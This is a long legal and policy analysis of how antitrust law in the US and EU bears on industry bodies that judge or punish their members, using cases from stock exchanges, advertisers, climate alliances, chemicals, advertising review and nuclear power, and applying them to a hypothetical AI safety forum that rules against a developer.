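In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held the Exchange immune from an antitrust suit over the fixed commissions its members charged on trades of less than $500,000. Richard Gordon had sued on behalf of small investors, who had to pay those commissions. Price-fixing is normally illegal per se, but the Securities Exchange Act gave the Securities and Exchange Commission direct power over the Exchange's commission rates. The Commission had studied and changed the rates over many years, and it had just ordered an end to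 fixed rates from May 1975. If an antitrust court could also rule on the rates, the Exchange could have received contradictory orders.

In the same year, Congress gave the Commission power to review exchanges' disciplinary decisions and refusals of access, which filled the gap that *Silver* had exposed. An exchange that punishes a member today therefore has a much stronger claim to immunity than it had in 1963. The same arrangement covers the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. They can appeal to the Commission.

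In July 2026, the Trump administration was considering a FINRA-style independent regulator to vet AI models, with input from the industry, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The report described an idea, not a published plan. If Congress created such a body and gave an agency the power to reverse its rulings, its findings and sanctions would have a good claim to immunity. If the White House only encouraged developers to set one up, the claim would be weak, because implied immunity depends on a conflict between antitrust law and a statute.

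### Asking the agencies in advance

An industry body without its own statutory protection can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before it acts. The letter states whether the department presently intends to challenge the plan. The body must describe the plan in full, and the department can later change its position. According to its rules, however, the department has never brought a criminal case against anyone who made a full disclosure and received a favourable letter.

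The FTC's commissioners and staff both issue advisory opinions. If the commissioners withdraw an opinion, they will not pursue the requester for what it did in good faith while relying on it. A staff opinion does not bind the commissioners.

Neither document stops a state attorney general from suing or a private plaintiff from seeking treble damages. A favourable letter is useful evidence of good faith and may persuade a judge, but it would not bind an expelled member.

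Both procedures are open to almost any planned conduct, so they could cover a finding against a member. Just Security objects that they often take months, which is far too slow for companies that need to share a warning. The objection is weaker for a disciplinary procedure, because a body could submit its rules once, including the standard of proof, how panel members are chosen and the range of penalties, and wait for the answer before it hears its first case. The letter would clear only the procedure, and the risk from each later verdict would still depend on its facts.

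Several of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November 2026 favoured this route for AI. One stressed the need for prompt replies. Another thought business review letters were well suited to the problem but wished for more confidence in the current agencies.

### Warnings about computer attacks

The agencies can also publish general guidance. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement on sharing information about cyber threats, because lawyers had been advising companies that talking to competitors was dangerous. The agencies said they did not believe antitrust was, or should be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The statement covered technical details, such as malware signatures and ways to block malware, but not prices, output, customers or business plans.

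Companies remained nervous, and in December 2015 Congress turned the policy into law. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, private firms do not violate antitrust law when they exchange such details or help each other for cybersecurity purposes. According to Just Security, the act may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made the law far more certain. Congress has not made the act permanent, and Roll Call reported in June 2026 that political objections had helped delay a long-term renewal.

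Neither the statement nor the act covers a finding about a competitor's conduct. A company may tell its competitors that an attacker is using a particular flaw, and they may all repair it. The agencies found this exchange of technical details easy to approve because it leaves each firm free to compete as before. If the competitors then ruled that the company had been negligent, the reasons for the protection would no longer apply.

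### Guidelines with no replacement

Companies used to rely on the agencies' 2000 guidelines for cooperation in general, until the outgoing Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, said the withdrawal was "made entirely out of spite and resentment", according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentator's newsletter. The newsletter also reports that the public comment period on new guidelines closed in May 2026.

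In November the Chamber's experts were still discussing AI guidance as something the agencies might issue, which suggests no replacement had appeared by then. Companies in December 2026 must therefore rely on the case law, the 2014 statement on cyber threats and the slow case-by-case procedures.

Many of the comments asked for help with AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, wanted clear safe harbours for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. According to Just Security, the research organisation RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks were among those that urged guidance. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* (Felstead, 2025) had already surveyed possible reforms, and a shorter version in Lawfare suggested that the agencies could simply announce that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

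Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*, however, reports that the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia opposed exceptions for particular industries.

The new guidelines may not help a disciplinary body much, even once they are issued. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, proposed a safety zone for joint research by companies with up to 25% of a market, according to AI Central. A body that includes most of the leading firms in its industry would be well above that share, and judging a member's conduct is not research. The agencies could add a passage on enforcing safety rules, but the published requests are mostly about research, security and information sharing.

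### The exemption that senators drafted for AI

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, first tried to extend the approach of the 2015 cybersecurity act to AI through an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July prints the text, which the Senate had not yet taken up. Representative Bob Latta drafted a parallel provision, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. On 23 July the senators introduced a separate bill, and Latta and Representative George Whitesides introduced one in the House.

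The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect two activities. Companies could exchange information or assistance about certain AI risks, and they could agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI in order to reduce those risks. The risks include:

- theft or copying of a model by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security
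- substantial help in making biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee an AI system or shut it down
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers.

A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct had another purpose. Firms that received information would need internal controls to keep it from being used for other purposes. Before a joint delay, the companies would have to send the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The department could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall danger.

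The bill does not mention findings or discipline. Its first part might still cover some of the work that leads to a finding, because its protected purposes include evaluating, testing and investigating a risk. Suppose an industry body learns that a member has released a model that can help people make a biological weapon. If the other members exchange test results to find out how dangerous the model is, they have a good claim to the exemption. If they then publish a ruling that the member broke its safety framework, their claim is much weaker, because they would have to prove that they were not also trying to embarrass a competitor. A ruling that a member missed a reporting deadline might not concern any of the listed risks.

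*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) describes the bill as prohibiting boycotts, but the bill's sentence about boycotts limits only the first part, on exchanging information. The second part allows agreements that limit the "deployment" or "use" of AI, and it does not say that the AI must belong to one of the companies that agree. Members who jointly refused to host a competitor's dangerous model could therefore argue that they were limiting its deployment. They would need to give notice first and prove that they had the exclusive purpose the bill requires, and a judge might well reject the argument given what the sponsors said. It would still be sensible for Congress to close the gap or decide openly to allow such refusals.

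The July amendment protected only the exchange of information for coordinating a delay, while the later bill also protects the agreement to delay.

The bill's supporters included Google, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Gail Slater, who headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in 2025. People who helped shape the bill through a group called the Law Reform Institute argued for it in Just Security. Their best argument, which is correct, is that agency guidance can't protect anyone from private plaintiffs. They also note that public safety is a weak justification under the rule of reason, as the engineers' 1978 case showed.

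The exemption has not become law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow version in the defence legislation earlier in the year. Lawmakers were still negotiating the final defence bill at the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), whose account of the talks is about controls on chip exports. PYMNTS reported in September that a proposal for an antitrust waiver had met resistance from some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies, who feared that it would strengthen the largest developers.

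### What the enforcers said

Some AI companies wanted more than the senators had offered. In September 2026, after Amodei called for slower development, two current and two former heads of the antitrust agencies responded. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, collects their statements.

Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both. Lina Khan, who led the FTC before him, argued that existing law could deal with dangerous products and contained no exemption for AI.

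Stanley Woodward, who was running the Antitrust Division, was the most open to helping. He thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety, offered to meet any developer with a concern, and alluded to the 2014 statement on cyber threats as a model. According to a Bloomberg headline that month, the government was weighing guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, said legitimate cooperation on safety needed no exemption because antitrust law did not prohibit it.

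The four disagree less than their tone suggests. All of them think existing law is adequate, and none supports protecting a joint slowdown. Kanter's argument is sound, but it does not address the companies' worry about private lawsuits, which can take a firm years to fight even if it wins. The Mondaq article also notes that aggressive private litigants may sue even if regulators approve.

The officials were answering a question about cooperation and pace, and in the statements Mondaq collects, none of them discussed a body that rules on its own members. If the agencies follow the 2014 model in their guidance, they will tell developers that they may exchange technical warnings, but not whether they may announce that a competitor broke its safety promises.

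### Judgment by outsiders

The FRONTIER Act, a bill on AI safety, would make antitrust protection for such announcements less necessary. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful models to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, submit to review by independent verification organizations.

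This is the only AI bill of the group that centres on judging developers' conduct. An adverse review from an organisation that competitors do not control would raise far fewer antitrust problems than a verdict from a committee of rivals. Congress, rather than an agreement among developers, would require the developer to accept the review. The antitrust protection would weaken if the large developers controlled the organisation through its board or funding, or if they agreed to stop dealing with any firm that failed. *American Needle* and *North Carolina Dental* both show that judges look at who actually makes the decisions.

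In September the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of changes that would let stricter state laws survive, but not the full revised text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, and that the new version would add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. The Democrats won both chambers in November. Any bill the current Congress has not passed by early January 2027, including the Banks–Schiff exemption, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

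## Has antitrust risk stopped other industry bodies from enforcing their rules?

In 2024 an antitrust suit led the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), an advertisers' body, to close within three days, long before a judge considered whether it had done anything wrong. Antitrust's role is less clear in other cases. Alliances of banks, insurers and asset managers weakened their climate rules or disbanded while American states were investigating their members, but they would have faced political pressure anyway. Chemical companies barely enforced their own safety code for years, and antitrust was at most part of the reason. However, two American bodies have judged companies since the 1970s without a statute like the one that protects hospitals when they review their doctors.

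### Advertisers and the owner of X

The World Federation of Advertisers set up GARM in 2019 to help large brands keep their advertisements away from content such as terrorist videos. GARM's tools included a Brand Safety Floor, which described content that no advertiser should support, and a framework for judging what appears next to an advertisement. According to WFA (2024), brands used these tools independently to write their own policies.

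On 6 August 2024 X Corp., which owns the social network formerly called Twitter, sued the federation and several large companies, claiming that advertisers had used GARM to organise a boycott and withhold billions of dollars in advertising after Elon Musk bought the network in 2022. Two days later GARM said it would halt its activities because it could not afford to fight the suit, as Webster (2024) reported in *Fortune*. The federation confirmed the closure on 9 August and blamed allegations that it said had misconstrued GARM's purpose and drained its finances.

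The federation stayed open, fought the case and won in the trial court in March 2026. The advertisers argued that each of them had decided separately to spend its money elsewhere because it doubted X's commitment to brand safety, according to Reuters' *Musk's X Lawsuit Over Ad Boycott Dismissed* (2026). Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the suit without a trial on that question. She held that X had not suffered the kind of harm that antitrust law exists to prevent, because it had not claimed that the boycott would help a competing social network corner the market (quoted in Business Standard's *Elon Musk's X loses case alleging advertiser boycott of its platform*). She had already dismissed a similar suit by the video platform Rumble.

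X appealed. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine*, which supports neither side, explains the main objection to Boyle's reasoning. The institute argues that judges should decide whether a boycott harmed competition separately from whether the plaintiff's loss came from that harm, and should assume the boycott was unlawful when deciding the second question. X's lost revenue then clearly counts as antitrust injury, because the advertisers allegedly caused it by refusing to buy ads. The institute took no position on whether the boycott had harmed competition.

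The Justice Department also told the appeals court that Boyle had made a mistake (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Backs X Corp.'s 5th Circ. Advertiser Boycott Appeal*). Yun (2026) agreed in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, pointing out that the engineers' society and the Indiana dentists had harmed the people they dealt with, not a competitor. In November the brands asked the court to uphold the dismissal (Perlman, 2026, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*).

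By then the federation had settled. On 29 July 2026, four months after winning in the trial court, it announced that it would not "form or restart GARM or a similar initiative" (WFA, 2026).

GARM is strong evidence that the cost of a lawsuit can close a small industry body, whatever the merits of the case. It is weaker evidence about bodies that judge their own members, because GARM's advertisers were X's customers, not its competitors. Boyle's reasoning depended on this. Competitors who jointly condemn a firm may win the customers it loses, so they could not easily rely on her ruling even if the appeals court upholds it.

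### The FTC and the advertising agencies

In April 2026 the FTC accused WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, agency groups that buy advertising space for brands, of colluding since 2018 to impose common brand safety standards. According to the FTC, they had worked with their main competitors, Omnicom and IPG, through trade associations on a Brand Safety Floor aimed at "misinformation". Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and 'unlawful collusion' between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu* identifies GARM as one of those associations and reports that the three companies settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing.

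Omnicom and IPG had accepted similar terms in September 2025 to get their merger approved. Havas was the last of the six largest groups to settle. Its order forbids it to agree with others on common brand safety standards, or to restrict advertising on politically motivated criteria. The FTC approved the Havas case 1–0, with another commissioner recused, and a federal court then made the order binding.

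The FTC makes both an antitrust complaint and a political one. The antitrust complaint is conventional. The agencies compete for clients, and if they all adopt the same standard, a client cannot get a better one by switching agencies. The political complaint is that the standards deprived publishers with certain viewpoints of advertising income. For antitrust purposes, it should not matter which viewpoints were affected, since an agreement to avoid gambling sites would raise the same question about competition between agencies.

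Politicians were criticising GARM before X sued. AdNews' *Elon Musk and advertisers make up* reports that the House Judiciary Committee said it had found evidence of boycotts against disfavoured platforms and news organisations. *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger*, by the consumer group Public Knowledge, argues that the order was mainly political. It also says the order misunderstands the business, because advertisers set their own brand safety standards in their contracts with agencies.

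The FTC probably would not have chosen these defendants under every administration. But the orders have the force of law, and any association that writes a common standard for its members can see that the FTC has treated such a standard as collusion. Because the agencies settled, no court has decided whether the FTC was right.

### Banks, insurers and asset managers

In 2020 and 2021, financial companies formed several alliances whose members promised to cut the greenhouse gas emissions connected with their business to net zero by 2050. The alliances had few ways to punish a member beyond expelling it. Even so, American critics argued that companies jointly promising to withdraw from fossil fuels were organising a boycott.

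The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance is the best evidence that antitrust mattered. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, left on 31 March 2023. It said insurers could hardly pursue climate goals together without material antitrust risk, and that it would pursue its own goals alone. Six weeks later, 23 state attorneys general wrote to the members, warning of possible antitrust violations and demanding information. AXA, Allianz and Swiss Re had all left by the end of May. The alliance then dropped its deadlines for members to set emission targets, and it closed in 2024.

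The insurers had a specific legal reason to worry. Congress has exempted much of the insurance business from federal antitrust law where states regulate it, but the exemption does not cover boycotts, so an agreement to stop insuring coal mines would have been open to legal challenge. Munich Re left before the attorneys general wrote their letter and kept its climate goals, so antitrust was probably not just an excuse to drop them.

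The banks' alliance is harder to interpret. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general demanded documents about it from the six largest American banks. All six stayed in for more than two years, then left between 6 December 2024 and 7 January 2025, after Donald Trump's election but before his inauguration. Antitrust law had not changed, though the banks could reasonably expect more hostile enforcement. Texas and other states had also passed laws against doing business with financial companies that shunned fossil fuels, which would have put pressure on the banks even without antitrust law. In April 2025 the remaining members dropped their obligation to align with the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, but companies kept leaving, and the alliance shut down in October.

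In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, claiming they had used their shares in competing coal companies to reduce coal supply. BlackRock left the asset managers' alliance in January 2025, saying its membership had led to legal inquiries, and the alliance suspended its work a few days later. In August 2025 a federal judge let most of the states' case proceed. But the suit concerned the effect of shareholders' power on coal output, so its outcome would not show whether an alliance may discipline a member for missing a climate target.

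### A television code that a court struck down

The clearest American case of antitrust law ending an industry code is much older. The National Association of Broadcasters had a code that limited how many commercials television stations could show, and stations that followed it could display a seal of approval. The Justice Department sued in 1979, and in 1982 a federal judge held one of the code's advertising rules illegal per se. The rule barred advertisers from promoting two or more unrelated products in a commercial shorter than a minute, so an advertiser with two small products had to buy more time than it wanted.

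The association agreed to give up its advertising limits and soon abandoned the whole code, including programme standards that the government had not challenged in the suit. Antitrust law clearly caused this retreat, but the judge condemned the rule itself, and enforcement ended because the association no longer had a code.

### The chemical industry's velvet glove

Nash found that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or the government distrusts or considers unsafe. The chemical industry faced such concerns after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

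The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. One code required them to keep reducing waste but did not say by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive, but the programme did not require anyone from outside to check it.

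King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published in 2000, tested whether the programme had reduced pollution.

1. They took the emissions reports that American factories had to file with the government for 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 chemical facilities that belonged to about 1,500 companies.
2. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
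3. They estimated how much a factory of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry and each year, and scored every factory by how far it was above or below that level. They then combined the scores of each company's factories.
4. They compared the yearly improvement of members, of which there were 130 in 1990 and 160 in 1996, with that of other chemical companies.

Members tended to be larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more than expected for their size and branch. They also improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed members' improvement, but more confident that it had not sped it up.

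Total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half over the period. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, but the members improved no faster than before. The statistical models explained little of the variation between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier.

The study did not compare the programme with a version that punished members. The suggestion that penalties would have helped comes from economic theory and a comparison with the nuclear industry. Lenox (2004) sets out the theory in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explaining that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to rely on the efforts of the others.

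### Whether antitrust explains the weak enforcement

King and Lenox wrote that the association had limited control over its members partly because antitrust rules often restrict penalties among competitors. They supported this with a 1985 article about self-regulation in general and cited no instance in which the association had considered a penalty and rejected it on legal advice. King later made the general point more cautiously, saying that administering sanctions "may violate antitrust laws", according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*.

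The association's own statements suggest that it held back from punishing companies because it preferred a lenient approach, not because of antitrust risk. Its policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored Responsible Care, so antitrust concerns had not stopped it from adopting a penalty, but it had expelled nobody by the time of the study. It told companies in one publication that they could "move at the pace that's right for them", and a board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". None of these statements, as King and Lenox quote them, mentions antitrust.

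Antitrust risk was also a weak reason for the association not to expel members. An expulsion would probably have been legal under the 1985 ruling on the office-supply cooperative, because a company that lost access to workshops and lobbying could still make and sell chemicals. It would have been much riskier for members to jointly refuse to buy from the company, but the association could have enforced its code without that.

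The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, could also have hired outside auditors from the start. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It later also required independent auditors to certify members' management systems. If fear of antitrust law had been the main obstacle, the association would have had a good reason to use auditors in 1989. The members' reluctance to let anyone check on them seems a better explanation, although the public evidence does not rule out that private legal advice played a part.

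### Competitors' complaints about advertisements

The National Advertising Division judges whether American advertisements are truthful. The advertising industry set it up in 1971, and it now belongs to BBB National Programs, a non-profit organisation. Most of its cases begin when a company challenges a competitor's claim, for example that a detergent removes more stains than other brands. The division's lawyers examine the evidence from both sides and publish a decision, which may recommend that the advertiser change or drop the claim.

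The division therefore publishes adverse findings about named companies at the request of their competitors, but several features reduce its antitrust risk.

- The people who decide are employees of the division, and they gain nothing if the advertiser loses sales.
- An advertiser can refuse to take part or to follow the decision. The division cannot fine it, and does not ask other companies to stop dealing with it.
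- If an advertiser refuses, the division usually refers the case to the FTC or another agency, which makes its own decision.
- The rule is that advertising must be truthful, which helps buyers and so helps competition.

Appeals go to panels made up mostly of people from advertisers and agencies. This would be a weakness if the rules did not disqualify anyone whose employer competes with the advertiser over the product concerned.

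A genuine request for government action has Noerr immunity, so an advertiser would struggle to win damages for a referral to the FTC. The published decision lacks that immunity, but it is an opinion that customers can ignore. The FTC has also encouraged bodies of this kind. In *Self-Regulation and Antitrust*, a speech he gave as FTC chairman, Pitofsky said the agency advised self-regulators on how to avoid antitrust problems.

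### Nuclear operators that grade each other

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspection teams include people from other operators, so the industry judges itself. INPO visits and grades each plant about every two years. It shares the grades with the operators' chief executives but does not publish them.

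INPO has little power to punish anyone itself, but it can show its plant assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator. The political scientist Joseph Rees, cited by King and Lenox, called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had shown it an assessment twice. The regulator then carried out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

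Confidential grades reduce antitrust risk because customers cannot react to them, but competitors could still use what they learn about each other's plants. The structure of the industry probably protected INPO more than confidentiality did. In its early decades, most members sold electricity in their own territories at prices regulators approved, so one operator could not take another's customers by grading its plant harshly.

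Without that protection, one arrangement around INPO would look risky. The operators also own a mutual insurer that considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so a company with a bad grade can pay more because of a judgment that other operators took part in. If the operators had competed for the same customers, that company could have called the higher premium a joint penalty imposed by its rivals. Some plants have competed in wholesale electricity markets since the 1990s, so the risk is probably larger now than when INPO began.

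### Law or design

The National Advertising Division and INPO have no antitrust exemptions of their own, and both have survived under the same Sherman Act that ended the broadcasters' code. Both leave serious penalties to a government agency, and the people who judge a company usually have little chance to profit from its failure. The division limited that chance by employing its own reviewers. At INPO, it was limited mostly by the way governments regulated electricity, which other industries cannot copy.

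These features do not fully explain who gets sued. GARM also described its standards as voluntary, and it had no power to fine anyone. But advertisers could use its standards to decide where to spend their money, and X said this had cost it billions of dollars. By contrast, an advertiser that loses a case at the National Advertising Division can usually rewrite the advertisement for much less than a lawsuit would cost. X also had a rich owner, and it complained about GARM when many politicians agreed with him.

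Two long-lived bodies are a small sample, and others with similar designs may have closed without attracting attention. The risk also depends on enforcers' attitudes. An FTC official recalled in a speech that early enforcers treated trade associations as "continuing conspiracies of their members" before the agencies became more tolerant. The 2026 orders against the advertising agencies show that this tolerance can shrink again without any change in the statute. Such a shift would be a particular problem for a body that relies on the FTC to act when a company ignores its findings.

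## Would a ruling on an AI developer's safety conduct break the law?

If an industry body found that an AI developer had broken its own safety promise, the finding would probably be lawful in the United States, and in the EU too if the procedure was fair. If the body's members then jointly withheld computing power until the developer complied, they would almost certainly break the law in both places. No court has decided such a case, so these predictions are based on older cases.

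### Six developers and an unfinished test

Six companies, A to F, make most of the advanced AI models that businesses use, and all six belong to a forum. Each has published its own safety framework. In its framework, D promises to finish testing a new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before releasing it. D releases a model with two weeks of those tests still to run, and a former employee tells the forum. The forum appoints a panel with one employee each from A, B, C, E and F. A, B and C also own cloud businesses, and D runs its models on chips rented from all three.

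The panel finds against D. The table gives the likely legal result of four steps the forum could take next. The confidence levels are rough judgments.

| What happens next | Likely US result | Likely EU result |
|---|---|---|
| The forum keeps the finding confidential | Lawful (high confidence) | Lawful if the members never see D's data (moderate confidence) |
| The forum publishes the finding | Lawful if the finding is accurate (fairly high confidence) | Lawful if the criteria are clear and D can appeal (moderate confidence) |
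| The forum expels D | Lawful unless D needs membership to compete (fairly high confidence) | Lawful if D can compete as well from outside, otherwise only if expulsion is proportionate (moderate confidence) |
| The members and their cloud businesses withhold services until D complies | Illegal (high confidence) | Illegal (high confidence) |

A court would probably find an agreement in nearly all of these situations, because employees of five competing companies made the decision and, under *American Needle*, judges would give little weight to the forum's name. The forum could argue that a decision with no effect on how its members compete is its own act, not an agreement among them, but that argument would work only for a confidential finding that nobody acts on.

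Together, the six companies probably have market power. They would point out that customers can also use models from developers outside the forum, including ones that anyone can download. D would answer that its customers need the most capable models, which only the six make.

### What the rivals would learn from the investigation

To decide whether D finished its tests, the panel would want D's test results, a description of what the model can do, and the emails in which D's managers chose the release date. It might also learn about D's next model. If B discovered that this model was six months away and poor at writing software, B could delay its own release or raise its prices, knowing that D would not take its customers.

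Mayer Brown (2026) describes two legal theories about information exchanges of this kind. If companies share information to support a price-fixing agreement or similar conspiracy, for instance to check that everyone is complying, the exchange is part of a per se violation. Otherwise the exchange itself may be unlawful, and courts judge it by its effects under the rule of reason.

The leading case on the rule-of-reason theory is *Todd v. Exxon*, which the federal appeals court in New York decided in 2001. An Exxon employee claimed that 14 oil and petrochemical companies had held down the pay of their managers and professional staff by surveying one another's salaries and meeting to discuss the results. The trial judge dismissed the suit, but the appeals court revived it. Then-Judge Sonia Sotomayor explained that an exchange of information can be unlawful even without an agreement on prices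 or pay, depending on the structure of the market and the nature of the information. An exchange is more likely to be unlawful if the data is current or forward-looking, identifies particular companies, or is unavailable to the public, or if the companies meet regularly to discuss it.

The file on D would be recent, secret and about one named company in a market with few competitors. But it would contain no prices, and D might be the only company sharing information. A plaintiff would have to show that the rivals had used the information to compete less. The antitrust risk would grow if the forum investigated each member in turn, because all six would then regularly see one another's plans.

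EU law is stricter about a single disclosure. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone operators that had discussed dealers' pay at one meeting, the Court of Justice held that one meeting can be enough to break competition law. The Court also presumes that companies that stay in the market use what they learn. The Commission's Horizontal Guidelines treat exchanges about future product characteristics that matter to consumers as restrictions by object. If the panel's file contained such information, the forum could not rely on the Wouters test, however good its reasons for investigating. In Europe, the investigation could therefore be riskier for the forum than a confidential finding.

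The forum could reduce the risk by having outsiders hold the data, as companies planning a merger often do with a "clean team" of people who have no say in either company's commercial decisions. But litigation over RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, shows that using an outside firm does not by itself remove the risk. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) describes how a federal judge in Tennessee let a suit go ahead under the rule of reason because the software allegedly used pooled data from competing landlords to recommend rents. According to Steptoe's *Antitrust and AI Agreements Beyond Price Fixing*, several defendants in the government's case have accepted court orders not to use such software if it relies on competitors' confidential data.

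The problem in the RealPage suits is what competitors allegedly got back from the outside firm. D's rivals would learn much less if the outsiders reported only whether D had finished the promised tests before release. The outsiders should not disclose the scores, the unreleased models or the launch schedule, and the panel should not ask for the working papers.

### A finding without a penalty

A confidential finding hardly restrains competition. D keeps its customers and cloud contracts, and would have trouble proving any loss. The forum would hardly need to justify the finding, and US antitrust law would not require a hearing. The main danger is that members act on the finding privately. If A's cloud business doubled D's prices a week after A's employee sat on the panel, D would argue that the finding was the first step in a plan.

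D could lose many customers if the forum publishes its finding, but US courts have usually treated an association's published criticism as an opinion that buyers can ignore, as in *Schachar* and *Consolidated Metal*. The forum also has a reasonable justification for publishing, because customers cannot see D's tests and so cannot tell whether it kept its promise. D might survive a motion to dismiss by alleging that its rivals wrote the finding to take its customers. To win, it would have to show harm to competition, which is hard if customers can choose among five other large developers.

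D's chances would improve if the finding was wrong. Suppose the panel left out that D had replaced the unfinished test with a better one, as its framework allowed. The case would then look more like *Hydrolevel*, where a technically misleading answer helped one competitor against another. Because D's competitors sit on the panel, a jury would find it easier to believe the omission was deliberate.

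In the EU, if a court found that publication restricted competition, it would have to pass the Wouters test. The panel would also have to meet the standards of the skating judgment, including clear criteria. Outsiders can check whether D completed the tests listed in its framework before release, but a criterion such as "D acted irresponsibly" leaves the panel too much discretion.

### Expulsion from the forum

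If D is expelled, it loses its seat at meetings and its share in joint research, but it can still build and sell models. Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, an American court would apply the rule of reason, and D would probably lose the case. The result could change if membership became essential, for example because government departments bought models only from members.

If members warn each other about new cyberattacks and D cannot get those warnings elsewhere, D might argue that the forum controls something it needs to compete. Cutting D off from the warnings would also defeat the purpose, since D's model would become easier to attack. The forum could avoid both problems by taking away D's vote and its right to call itself a member, while still sending it the warnings.

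If the forum gave D no hearing, D might also have a claim under state law. In the EU, a penalty that significantly hurt D's ability to compete would have to be proportionate to the breach. Expelling D over two weeks of unfinished tests, with no earlier warning, would be hard to defend. The forum would have a stronger defence if its published rules provided for a warning, then a suspension, and expulsion only for repeated or deliberate breaches.

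### Withholding cloud services

If A, B and C agreed in the forum to stop renting chips to D, an American court would probably hold the agreement illegal per se. Competitors would be cutting off a rival's essential supply, much as the dressmakers cut off shops and the stock exchange disconnected Silver's telephone lines. E and F own no cloud business, but they could also be liable if they joined the plan.

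The promise to restore services once D complied would not help. In 1983, lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees, arguing that better pay would give their clients better lawyers. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se, even though it assumed their cause was good.

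The members might also argue that D accepted the forum's bylaws, including the penalty. D could probably still sue, because in 1968 the Supreme Court allowed muffler dealers to challenge restrictions in franchise agreements they had signed.

If D can easily rent chips elsewhere, the argument for per se treatment is weaker, and the forum has some hope of a full rule-of-reason trial. But moving a large model to another provider takes time, and D might not find enough chips at short notice.

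The result would be similar under EU law. The Commission would probably treat the agreement as a restriction by object, since it resembles the Dutch ban on renting cranes from uncertified firms but targets a direct competitor. The members could try to justify it under Article 101(3), but they would have to prove that no milder measure, including a complaint to a regulator, would have worked.

A cloud business can refuse to serve D if it decides alone. A could put a safety condition in its own contracts and enforce it against D, because in the United States a company may generally choose its customers. A company that dominates the market has less freedom to do this, especially in Europe. If A, B and C all dropped D in the same week, after their employees had sat on the panel together, a judge would readily infer that they had agreed to do it.

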